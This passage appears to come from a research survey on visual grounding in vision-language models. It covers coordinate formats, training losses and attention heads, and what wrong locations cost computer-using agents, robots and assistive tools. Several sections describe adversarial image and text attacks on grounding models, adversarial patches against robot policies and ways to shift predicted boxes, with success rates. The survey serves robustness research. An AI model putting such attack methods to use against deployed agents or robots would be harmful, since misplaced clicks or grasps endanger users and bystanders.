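
*VLATTACK* comes closer to that. The attacker has the pre-trained model but not the version fine-tuned for grounding, which they can only query. For an image $I$ and phrase $T$, the attack looks for an altered image $I'$ whose features differ as much as possible from the original's at every stage of the pre-trained model, by minimising

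$$\sum_{i}\cos\big(F^{i}_{\text{img}}(I),F^{i}_{\text{img}}(I')\big)+\sum_{k}\cos\big(F^{k}_{\text{joint}}(I,T),F^{k}_{\text{joint}}(I',T)\big).$$

The features $F_{\text{img}}$ come from the image encoder and $F_{\text{joint}}$ from the layers that combine image and text. If the altered image alone does not change the answer, the attack tries replacing a word with a near-synonym, and then changes the image and the text together. The success rate is the share of 5,000 originally correct predictions whose IoU falls to 0.5 or below.

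Attacks that changed only the image succeeded 91.0% of the time on UniTAB and 46.4% on OFA, while those that changed only the words succeeded 6.4% and 4.7% of the time. The budget was 4/255 for grounding and 16/255 for other tasks, on the grounds that changing even a single coordinate can greatly affect the result. UniTAB still failed more often at grounding than at question answering, where the attack success rate was 62.2%. OFA failed less often at grounding, but this doesn't show that its grounding is more robust, because the budget was smaller. The two models have similar structures, so the gap between them may come from training. UniTAB's pre-training concentrated on linking words to boxes, while OFA's covered a wider range of tasks.

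None of these attacks tried to put the box in a particular place. *OT-Attack* (2023) repeated the test on RefCOCO+ and left accuracy at 56.3% on the validation set. If the clean score was the one Lu and colleagues reported, this was an even smaller drop. Attack papers have continued to test grounding as a secondary task. *VEAttack* (2025), which alters an image using only the vision encoder, reports its grounding results in an appendix. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, it cut the accuracy of ReCLIP, a grounding method built on the CLIP encoder, from 48.2% to 27.1% on the RefCOCO validation set. In 2024, however, Gao and colleagues made grounding the main target.

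### Changing the query

Language researchers had meanwhile been changing the phrases given to grounding models to test whether the models understood them, usually without considering an attacker. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, trained and tested two systems on RefCOCOg phrases with the words in random order. Accuracy fell from 70.5 to 67.5% for one and from 68.4 to 63.0% for the other. A version of the better system that never saw the phrase still picked the right object 41.1% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. The dataset made this easier, because an object could be a target only if the image contained others of the same kind, which ruled out many candidates.

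In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) tested how much word order matters to people. They shuffled the words of each RefCOCOg test phrase and asked five workers to choose the object it referred to from a set of boxes. At least three workers still chose correctly for 83.7% of the phrases, which became the "easy" set. The remaining 1,568 became the "hard" set. Other workers then wrote new versions of the hard phrases that kept most of the words but referred to a different object. For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". Three more people checked each of the 3,704 new phrases.

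| | Easy | Hard | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| CMN | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MAttNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People | 98% | 95% | 96% |

The original test set consists mostly of easy phrases, so ViLBERT scored 83.6% overall despite its weakness on the harder ones. Also training it on a related question-answering task raised its accuracy on the rewritten phrases to 73.9%, still far below the human score.

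Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, removed information instead. "A white bird stands behind two brown birds" can become "A white bird" if there is only one white bird, and the correct box stays the same. In a sample of test phrases, 46.2% contained some such redundant detail. Their tool, PEELING, works in four steps:

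1. ChatGPT splits the phrase into an object and its properties.
2. The tool builds shorter phrases from the object and some of the properties, or from the object alone.
3. A question-answering model looks at the image and checks, with three questions, that the shorter phrase fits only one object and that reflections do not confuse matters.
4. The tool translates the phrase into German and back, swaps a word for a synonym and adds a typing error.

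On these phrases, the accuracy of OFA fell from 89.3 to 68.0% on RefCOCO, from 84.4 to 64.0% on RefCOCO+ and from 86.5 to 72.7% on RefCOCOg. Chang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that about 10% of the phrases for RefCOCO, 7% for RefCOCO+ and 4% for RefCOCOg no longer identified the right object. Invalid phrases could account for up to about half of the drop on RefCOCO. The rewording in the last step also contributed at least as much as the missing properties, so the drop is partly due to spelling mistakes.

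Newer models still have this problem. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the words of each phrase in random order and tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model. Its accuracy fell from 92.7 to 82.8% on RefCOCO and from 89.9 to 75.3% on RefCOCOg. When they replaced every phrase with "the one", the model still found the target in 35.1% of RefCOCO cases. Their own dataset shares its name with Akula and colleagues' set of rewritten phrases but is a different dataset. In it, at least two similar objects compete and the phrases contain little redundant detail. The model scored 58.3% on this dataset with the phrases intact.

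In an attack on a deployed system, the user normally writes the query and the attacker controls something in the image, so these tests provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could move a predicted box. They do suggest a weakness an attacker could exploit, because if a model relies mostly on the noun, an altered image that works for one phrase may also work for others with the same noun.

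### What carries over to grounding

The search procedure carries over to grounding models almost unchanged, because it needs only a gradient and a loss. Chen and colleagues' caption attack could be applied almost directly to models that write coordinates as text, with the coordinates of a chosen place as the target sentence. One difference is that distance matters for coordinates, and a loss on words does not measure it. If the target is 0.49, the loss can penalise 0.50 as heavily as 0.90, although a click at 0.50 might be close enough.

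Attacks on vision encoders should also carry over to grounding, since a grounding model often shares its encoder with models for other tasks. The results for *VEAttack* support this, at least for untargeted attacks. For text-guided detectors, the methods for hiding and inventing objects correspond directly to lowering and raising the match between a region and the words. Printed patches could carry over too, though this is harder because the patch must work for whatever the user types.

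Attacks are less certain to transfer to models other than the one they were made on. Lu and colleagues found that image-caption pairs made with Co-Attack on ALBEF disrupted caption retrieval 77.2% of the time on ALBEF, but only 15.2% on TCL, a model with the same architecture and different training. Adding momentum, a standard method for making classifier attacks transfer, raised the rate on TCL to 25.4% but lowered it on ALBEF to 64.9%. With a simpler attack that changed image and text separately, momentum made transfer slightly worse.

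Attacks failed to transfer partly because an image has many correct captions. In about half of the failures, the altered image had moved away from the caption used in the attack but was still close to another one. Lu and colleagues therefore pushed each image away from about five captions at once, which raised the success rate on TCL to 45.4%. Grounding has a similar problem because several phrases can describe the same object, and the same remedy could apply. *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025) tested for this problem in referring segmentation by building the altered image with one randomly chosen phrase per object and then trying other phrases.

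Earlier research on attacking classifiers and captioners had not defined what counts as a successful attack on a box, so the side tests used the IoU threshold of 0.5 from ordinary accuracy tests. A box can fall below that threshold and still give a correct click, so the 93.4% success rate against UniTAB does not show how many clicks would have missed.

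## Language models that write coordinates, 2023 to 2026

A text-guided detector has a dedicated output for boxes. Since 2023, developers have also trained general vision-language models to write locations as part of their text, just as the models write captions. One model can then describe a picture, work through a long instruction and output a place to click. *ExpVG* (Kang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Pix2Seq, which divided the image into numbered bins and predicted each coordinate by choosing a bin.

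### From screenshot to click

Most of these models consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Given a screenshot and an instruction, they produce a click as follows:

1. **Patches.** A program resizes the image and cuts it into small squares. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often study, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into a grid of 24 by 24 patches.
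2. **Vision encoder.** A transformer turns every patch into a vector. Most encoders follow the design of CLIP, which learned to match whole images to their captions.
3. **Connector.** A small network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Some connectors also merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence.
4. **Language model.** The language model takes in the image vectors and the instruction as one sequence. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character such as a digit.
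5. **Generation.** The model adds the most probable token to the sequence and computes the next one, until the coordinates are complete.
6. **Parsing.** An ordinary program finds the numbers in the text and converts them to pixels. If they describe a box, the program clicks its centre.

For an image $I$ and a query $q$, the probability of a whole answer $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

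$$p(s\mid I,q)=\prod_t p(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},I,q).$$

Every digit therefore depends on the digits before it. Once the model has written a 5 as the first of three digits, the coordinate must be between 500 and 599. If the text contains no valid coordinates, the program has nothing to click.

CLIP is an awkward starting point for locating objects, because the captions it learns from rarely depend on exactly where an object is. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, note that CLIP struggles with the pixel-level precision that localisation requires. Resolution is another limit. LLaVA-1.5 pads a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels to a square before shrinking it, so each patch covers 80 by 80 pixels of the original and may contain several icons. InternVL-3.5, a newer model, cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, encodes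 them separately and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. It also merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, leaving 256 per tile. With six tiles and the thumbnail, an image takes up 1,792 places in the sequence.

### Formats for a location

Many models use a grid from 0 to 1000 in both directions, whatever the size of the image. If a button in a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels has the box [960, 540, 1152, 594], its box on the grid is [500, 500, 600, 550], found by dividing each x by 1920 and each y by 1080, then multiplying by 1000. The button's centre on the grid is (550, 525), which the parsing program converts back to the pixel (1056, 567). One unit on the grid is 1.92 pixels horizontally and 1.08 vertically, so rounding moves a coordinate by less than a pixel.

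Models differ in how they express this location:

| Format | Output for the button | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals as text | [0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.55] | Shikra, LLaVA-1.5 |
| Integers as text | [500, 500, 600, 550] | MiniGPT-v2, the Qwen-VL line |
| Location tokens | Special tokens that exist only to name places | Kosmos-2, OFA |
| Numbered marks | The number that a program has printed on the button | Set-of-Marks |
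| Coordinate-free heads | An internal vector, which an extra network turns into a place | LISA, GUI-Actor |
| Outside detector | A phrase, which a separate detector turns into a box | Llama 3.2 with Grounding DINO |

Integer formats use different scales. Some models write coordinates from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1000, while Ferret and MM1.5 don't divide by the size of the image. If a parser uses the wrong scale, the click will land in the wrong place even when the model has located the target correctly.

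Location tokens keep the output short and easy to parse, but the model has to learn their vectors from scratch. *GAVEL* (2026), for example, adds 1,025 new tokens to a model's vocabulary for coordinates from −512 to 512. Ordinary numbers already appear many times in a language model's training text. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit suggest that the model learns something about the order of numbers from this, which could explain why plain numbers sometimes work better. Plain digits also have a drawback, because the model uses the same token "3" for a coordinate and for the number of cats in a picture.

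Kang, Zhuang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same 112,370 conversations about object locations, varying only the format in which the model gave a location. Integers from 0 to 100 did best, scoring 79.4% on the RefCOCO validation set against 78.6% for decimals. Location tokens did much worse than integers, and decoding an internal vector did worst. Integers may have done best because the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 already writes them when asked for a box without being given an image.

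They also found that coordinates relative to the image's size worked better than coordinates in pixels. With relative coordinates, 50 means halfway across in every image, so the training examples are concentrated on fewer values. These results come from an older model and a single pass through the data, which may not have been enough for the newly added networks to learn their task. The test also used an unusual set of only ten location tokens, "Loc0" to "Loc9", which the model combined like digits.

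*ResAgent* (2026) has a more basic objection to coordinates as text, that neither digits nor special tokens encode the continuity of space, and works with points in the image instead. Kang, Zhuang and colleagues had already tested whether the trained model's internal vectors for the coordinates it wrote were more similar when the numbers were closer together. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model had apparently learned a good deal, but far from everything, about which places are near each other.

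Marks and outside detectors suit models that have not been trained in grounding. With marks, the language model has to read the right number, and it can choose only among regions that the segmenter has found. *GroundSight* (2025) passes queries to Grounding DINO because Llama 3.2 had not been specifically trained to write boxes. The paper also describes an attempt to train BLIP-2, an older model, to produce boxes itself. BLIP-2's best IoU on RefCOCOg was 0.46, below the usual threshold for a correct box.

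### What a wrong digit costs

When a model writes numbers digit by digit, the digits are far from equally important. A coordinate $c$ with digits $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ has the value

$$c=100\,d_1+10\,d_2+d_3 .$$

In the example, the correct click is (550, 525) and the button runs from 500 to 600 horizontally. A one-unit error in one digit of the x coordinate has these effects:

| Written x | Wrong digit | Movement on the grid | Movement on the screen | Result |
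|---|---|---|---|---|
| 551 | Ones | 1 | 2 pixels | Hits the button |
| 560 | Tens | 10 | 19 pixels | Hits the button |
| 650 | Hundreds | 100 | 192 pixels | Misses |

Small targets leave less room for error. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, a one-unit error in the tens digit moves the click by 38 pixels, enough to shift it from the centre of an average ScreenSpot-Pro target to the edge.

Ordinary training ignores these differences. Its loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. If the first digit should be 5, and the model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the 0.3 is on 9 instead, the loss is the same, although the mistake would move the click by 400 units rather than 100. The loss is also the same for the ones digit, where a mistake hardly matters. *MissClick* (Ran and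 Zhao, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this mismatch between the loss and the click.

### Training that takes distance into account

One remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the error. *PanoGrounder* (2025), which locates objects in three-dimensional scenes, does this for every digit. If the correct digit is $X_i$ and the model gives digit $v$ the probability $P_i(v)$, the loss for that digit is

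$$L_i=-\log P_i(X_i)+\lambda\,\omega_i\sum_{v=0}^{9}P_i(v)\,|X_i-v|,$$

where $\omega_i$ is 100, 10 or 1 depending on the digit's position and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, and leaving out $\lambda$, the penalty is 100 × 0.3 × 1 = 30 when the stray probability is on 6, and 100 × 0.3 × 4 = 120 when it is on 9. In the ones digit, the same two mistakes cost 0.3 and 1.2.

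This penalty measures the distance between digits, which isn't always the distance between locations. Suppose the correct coordinate is 500 and the model is evenly split between 500 and 499. Half of the probability for the first digit is on 4, so the penalty is 50, although the two locations are adjacent. An even split between 500 and 590 gives a penalty of only 45.

Giving partial credit for nearby digits does not reliably help either. Kang, Zhuang and colleagues tested several versions of this technique, called label smoothing, and ordinary cross-entropy had a better average rank than any of them. A version that was stricter about the tens digit than the ones digit reduced accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set from 79.4% to 73.5% with integers, but by less than one point with decimals. Smoothing also made the model less sensitive to order, with a correlation of 0.47 instead of 0.64. However,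 the accuracy tests used an IoU threshold of 0.5, so they could have missed an improvement in the exact position of the box edges.

*IoU-PD* (2026) applies place value to distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. It weights each coordinate digit by its position and gives brackets and commas a neutral weight.

*Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) changes the coordinate tokens so that each of the 60 stands for an axis, a decimal place and a digit, such as "a 7 in the tens place of x". A box takes 12 tokens. All x coordinates from 470 to 479 share their first two tokens, so an example at 472 also helps the model learn to write 478. The scheme has the same problem near round numbers as the digit penalty, because 499 and 500 share no tokens.

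They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 80,000 RefCOCO examples and then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several boxes for the same phrase and a program gives each a reward, such as its IoU with the true box. Training then makes the boxes with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For a box with reward $r_i$, the strength of this push is

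$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} .$$

If four boxes have IoUs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the values of $A$ are about 1.2, 0.3, 0 and −1.5. The program computes the reward after parsing the coordinates, so a wrong hundreds digit lowers the reward more than a wrong ones digit without any special weighting. But if all four boxes miss the object, they all have an IoU of 0 and the model learns nothing from this reward.

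Zhu and colleagues report these shares of correct boxes on RefCOCO:

| Training | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One token for each of 1,000 coordinates | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| The same, with extra tuning | 74.0% | 26.3% |
| Hi-Token | 79.0% | 31.7% |
| Hi-Token, then reinforcement learning on IoU | 89.0% | 30.3% |
| Hi-Token, then reinforcement learning on the full reward | 93.1% | 33.4% |

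About two thirds of Hi-Token's initial advantage at the looser threshold disappeared once the older format was properly tuned. That older format has a separate token for every coordinate. The original Qwen2.5-VL already writes coordinates one digit at a time, so the results don't show how much Hi-Token improves on plain digits.

The IoU reward raised accuracy at the looser threshold by 10 percentage points but slightly reduced the share of nearly exact boxes. The full reward adds points for each coordinate within 50, 10 or 3 units of the correct one, and bonuses for boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Boxes that barely touch the object get none of these extra points, because they could otherwise earn them by getting one edge right. Without this rule, accuracy was 91.9% at the looser threshold and 31.3% at the stricter one.

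Training data can matter as much as the format or the loss. LLaVA-1.5's training conversations often ask about the same object twice, so the model can copy its second answer from the first. Kang, Zhuang and colleagues split these conversations up, which raised accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set from 79.4% to 83.9%. Most of that gain came from the longer training that resulted. Repeating some of the original conversations without splitting them gave 82.7%. For the same amount of training, repeating grounding examples gave 85.2%, compared with 81.6% for adding general questions about images.

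### Where the model locates the object

Researchers have looked for signs of an object's location inside the model before it writes the coordinates. A transformer contains many attention heads, which each calculate how much every token should draw on the tokens before it. For the last word of a query, a head's weights on the image patches form a rough map. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched for heads whose maps show the object the query describes.

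They used two criteria on 1,000 RefCOCO training examples. The head had to give enough of its attention to the image, at least 24% in the case of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its map also had to be concentrated in one place. To measure this, they marked all patches with above-average attention and grouped the ones that touched. If group $C_i$ contains a share $P(C_i)$ of the marked patches, the spatial entropy is

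$$H=-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i).$$

A single group has an entropy of 0, and two equal groups have an entropy of about 0.69. Neither criterion uses the object's true location, but the heads that most often had the lowest entropy tended to overlap best with the described object.

Summing the attention maps of three heads was enough to draw a box. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gave 86.5% on the RefCOCO validation set, close to the 86.8% of MDETR, a detector trained for the task. The best earlier method without grounding training reached 65.0%. Kang, Kim and colleagues found similar heads in ten models and call them an innate property of such models. This is doubtful for LLaVA-1.5, because the conversations that Kang, Zhuang and colleagues extracted from its training data contain RefCOCO boxes.

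The maps may be more accurate than the coordinates the model writes. When Kang, Zhuang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on its usual mix of data, it wrote a correct box for 81.6% of the same phrases. The two set-ups are not identical, but the gap suggests that some errors arise after the model has found the object, when it turns the location into numbers.

Attention maps show a correlation, and the model may not rely on them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested causes by changing the image vectors just before they entered the language model. Their test set had 2,248 objects in photographs from COCO. To make sure that the models were not guessing from the background, they kept only objects that the models no longer reported after a program had painted them out. The score is the average share of correct boxes at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

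| Change to the image vectors | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Blank out the object's vectors | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Blank out at least as many random vectors | 35.1% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
| Shuffle the vectors within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle all vectors | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The models depend on the vectors of the object itself. In another test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied some of these vectors into the area around the object, in no sensible order, and the predicted boxes grew to include the copies. The researchers conclude that the model draws its box around every place that contains features of the object, largely regardless of their arrangement. The shuffling results support this for LLaVA-1.5, but InternVL-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's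 description of the drop as slight.

If the conclusion holds, an attacker may be able to stretch or shift the box by making nearby patches resemble the object, without changing the object itself. The experiment altered vectors inside the model, however, so an attacker would still have to find a small change to the pixels that has the same effect.

In InternVL-3.5, most information about location comes from the thumbnail. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blanked out the object there, the score fell by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when they blanked it out only in the detailed tiles. For small objects, both views mattered, and the drops were 64.8 and 54.3 points. The study also found that a very small number of attention heads accounts for most of the causal effect. Naming an object and locating it depend on largely different heads, but locating it also requires the heads that identify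 it.

Other experiments confirm that some attention heads matter, but cast doubt on the usual ways of finding them. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), switching off heads that drew mainly on image patches inside an object's box made it harder for the model to predict the object's name than switching off random heads did.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways and took the top 100 each time. When two rankings read attention from different tokens, such as the last word instead of the whole query, they typically shared only 49 of their top 100 heads. Rankings made from two random halves of the same data shared at least 96.

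Kadir and Sonntag then tested what happened when they stopped sets of heads from attending to the image. For some sets, this made the model worse at naming what a photograph showed. The clearest effects came from heads that attended to the right region while the model was processing a phrase such as "Find the truck." Sets chosen from the last token's attention, which Kang, Kim and colleagues also used, did no more damage than random ones. When Kadir and Sonntag forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, none of the 12 sets steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers.

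Their tests used multiple-choice questions, so the heads may still be important for writing boxes. But the tests do show that a map over the right object is weak evidence that the model uses it. The same caution applies to defenders who watch a few heads to detect attacks and to attackers who target those heads.

### Grounding and invented objects

Some developers of grounding models reported that learning to locate objects made a model invent fewer of them. They usually tested this with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, saw two problems with this evidence. The questions don't test descriptions, which are mostly what people want from these models. The photographs also came from COCO, which is part of most models' training data, so the models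 would invent less than usual.

To isolate the effect, Geigle and colleagues trained models based on three language models, each with and without grounding data, and kept the rest of the training the same. The grounding data consisted of 640,000 examples that linked phrases to boxes and 150,000 captions with boxes for the objects they mentioned. They counted invented objects in the models' free-form image descriptions on COCO and on Objects365, a collection with more categories that the models had not seen in training.

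Grounding data had little or no effect with either descriptions or yes-or-no questions. Requiring the model to write a box for everything it mentioned slightly reduced the number of invented objects but made captions less detailed. The requirement usually did not stop the model from inventing things.

This is better evidence than the earlier claims because only the grounding data varied. But it comes from language models with at most 8 billion parameters, paired with a low-resolution vision encoder. Larger models with far more grounding data could behave differently.

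### Accuracy in late 2026

Scores on RefCOCO under the usual rule have almost stopped rising. In the 2025 comparison by Kang, Kim and colleagues, CogVLM scored 92.8% on the validation set and 94.8% on testA. Zhu and colleagues' best result in 2026 is 93.1%. RefCOCO's labels come from COCO and leave limited room for improvement. Schaumlöffel and colleagues had to correct missing objects and coarse outlines in COCO's labels before using its photographs in their experiments.

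The usual rule also hides large differences in precision. The model that scored 93.1% at an IoU of 0.5 reached an IoU of 0.95 for only 33.4% of the phrases. Shifting a box 200 pixels on a side by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically is enough to fail the stricter test, so some of the failures probably reflect how the annotators drew their outlines. The difference may still matter for a robot that needs to locate the edge of an object, but it will not affect an agent that clicks the centre of a large button.

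Different papers can report different scores for the same model and dataset. Zhu and colleagues report 70.4% on RefCOCO for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but Dong and colleagues measured 92.7%. A different prompt or a mistake in converting coordinates could cause this gap. Zhu and colleagues' comparisons between their own training methods are more reliable than their reported lead over other models.

The leading models score above 90% on ScreenSpot-v2, which is about as close to saturation as RefCOCO, so a small lead on either benchmark is weak evidence of which model is better.

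Tests of basic perception still expose large weaknesses, though most require answers in words or numbers instead of boxes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. Errors about things plainly visible in the image, such as the direction an object faces, accounted for 53%. Another 41% concerned things a viewer has to infer, such as what is behind an obstacle, and only 5% were errors of reasoning. Across tasks that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

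The gap between models and people was widest in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). Its tasks include counting separate regions or finding shapes that occur only once, which is difficult without looking around the image systematically. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 9 of 85 answers correct (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

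By November, the best models could solve most simple visual questions, but not consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions include how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and closely related questions.

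Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 73% doesn't show how often models misperceive ordinary images. But the inconsistency matters for grounding, because an agent may have to find dozens of targets in a row.

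## Robots, computer-using agents and assistive tools that act on a predicted location

A deployed agent has no annotated box, as a benchmark does, to show whether its predicted location is right. The prediction goes straight to a program that clicks, grasps or speaks. The harm a wrong location does depends on that program and on whether the location is checked before the action or only afterwards.

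### Computer-using agents

A computer-using agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click. A program carries out the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit give the example of updating a spreadsheet with new values, where the agent has to work out which cell comes first and then find that cell on the screen.

Developers build such agents in two ways. In the first, a single vision-language model receives the goal, the earlier actions and the screenshot, and outputs the next action with its coordinates. In the second, a planner chooses the next action and describes the target in words, for example "the Save button in the export window", and a separate grounding model converts the description into coordinates. The planner can be a strong general model that is poor at locating things, and the grounding model can be small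 because it only has to locate them.

When one model plans the action and another locates the target, a correct plan can still produce a wrong click. The grounding model may receive no information about the task except the planner's description of the target. If a settings page has one Delete button for a draft and another for the whole account, "the Delete button" fits both, and the grounding model can't identify the right one. A single model that does both jobs still has the goal available when it writes the coordinates, but it can also misplace the click, and it may leave no separate description to compare the click with.

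The errors of the two models compound. If the planner picks the right target 95% of the time and the grounding model finds it 95% of the time, one step succeeds about 90% of the time and ten steps in a row about 36% of the time. If the agent recognised every misplaced click and could try once more, ten steps would succeed about 58% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the wrong click did no damage and that the second attempt is independent of the first. A model that always chooses the most probable token will repeat its mistake if the screenshot is unchanged. The same problem arises if an attacker has altered the pixels on the screen, planted a backdoor in the model or displayed a fake pop-up, because the cause is still there on the second attempt.

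There are three ways to catch a wrong click. Before the click, a program can look up which element lies at the coordinates and compare its label with the planner's description. This works on many web pages, but not on a remote desktop that arrives as a plain image. Before a payment or a deletion, the agent can also ask the user to confirm. After the click, if the new screenshot shows that the wrong window has opened, the agent can go back. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit warn that without such recovery, a single grounding error can stall the agent and make the whole task fail.

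### Robots that receive a point

A robot can use a pointing model much as an agent uses a grounding model. For the request "pick up the mug by its handle", the path from words to movement is:

1. The pointing model returns a pixel $(u,v)$ on the handle.
2. A depth camera measures the distance $Z$ to whatever is at that pixel.
3. A program converts the pixel and the distance into a position in space.
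4. A grasp planner chooses how to place the gripper around that position.
5. A motion planner moves the arm there.

For an ordinary camera with focal length $f$ (in pixels) and image centre $(c_x,c_y)$, the third step is

$$X=\frac{(u-c_x)\,Z}{f},\qquad Y=\frac{(v-c_y)\,Z}{f}.$$

With a focal length of 600 pixels and a mug 60 cm away, each pixel of error in the predicted point moves the robot's target by 1 mm. An error of 30 pixels moves it by 3 cm, which is enough to miss a handle. Near the edge of an object, even a small pixel error can move the target much further. If the point lands just beside the mug, the depth camera measures the distance to the wall behind it, and the target may move by a metre or more.

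Large errors of this kind are the easiest to catch, because the motion planner can reject a position that the arm can't reach. The gripper's sensors can also detect that it has closed on nothing. Neither check helps if the model points at the wrong mug, because the grasp succeeds. Only a person or a second check of the image can then reveal the mistake.

### Robots with no explicit location

Vision-language-action models don't produce a point at all. They take camera images and an instruction and output movements. OpenVLA, an open model that most of the attack studies use, has the same basic parts as the language models that write coordinates. Its output is seven numbers, three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. The robot moves a little, the camera takes a new image, and the model computes the next action. If $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $l$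 the instruction and $s_t$ the state of the robot and its surroundings, then

$$a_t=f(x_t,l),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t).$$

To put a bowl on a plate, the model has to locate both, but their locations exist only in its internal vectors, so nobody can compare a predicted box with the instruction before the arm moves. Limits on speed and workspace can prevent dangerous movements, but they don't stop the arm from moving smoothly towards the wrong bowl. The model can correct a small error when the next image arrives, but this gives much less protection against an object that stays in view and disturbs every image.

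Researchers usually measure success in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite tests relations between objects, Object tests different things to pick up, Goal tests different aims, and Long has tasks with several steps. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA completes 76.5% of the tasks without an attack. Newer systems do much better. LaWAM, a 2026 model that also predicts how the scene will change, completed 99% of the tasks in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

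Success on a real arm can be much lower. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenVLA on an arm with a camera above the workspace, with 50 trials per task. OpenVLA put a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot in 72% of trials and moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58%.

### Finding objects for blind and low-vision users

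A blind person might point a phone at a shelf and ask an app where the cinnamon is. The app has to find the jar, turn its bounding box into a spoken direction or a changing tone, and keep updating the guidance as the phone and the hand move.

A blind user checks a predicted location mainly by touch. Keys feel different from a wallet, so a wrong direction wastes only some time. But two spice jars or two boxes of tablets may feel identical, and people are likely to ask for help when they can't tell objects apart by touch. One question in VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, is "How many tablets in this box?" Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit describe a grounded form of this task, in which the model also has to mark the part of the image that supports its answer. The mark would let a sighted helper check the answer quickly, but it does little for the blind person who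 asked.

Queries that match nothing are a particular problem for assistive tools, because a blind user, unlike a sighted one, may not know whether an object is in the picture. If a user sweeps a phone around a room and the keys are in one image out of four, a model that always returns a box will send the user in the wrong direction at least three times out of four, even if it always finds the keys when they are there. Accuracy on RefCOCO doesn't measure this error, because every phrase in the dataset has a target.

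None of the six attack studies described in the rest of this section tested an assistive tool. A phone's camera could pick up a printed pattern as easily as a robot's could, but the studies' failure rates come from robot arms and images of people, so they don't measure how often an assistive tool would mislead its user.

### Driving, and wrong boxes that look right

A passenger might ask a self-driving car to stop behind a particular pedestrian or vehicle. A grounding model returns a box around the target, and a planner uses the box to choose a path. Other sensors, such as radar, may contradict a wrong box, but the error is often not apparent from the box itself. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) point out in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* that a vision-language model gives no confidence score that the planner could use to reject the box.

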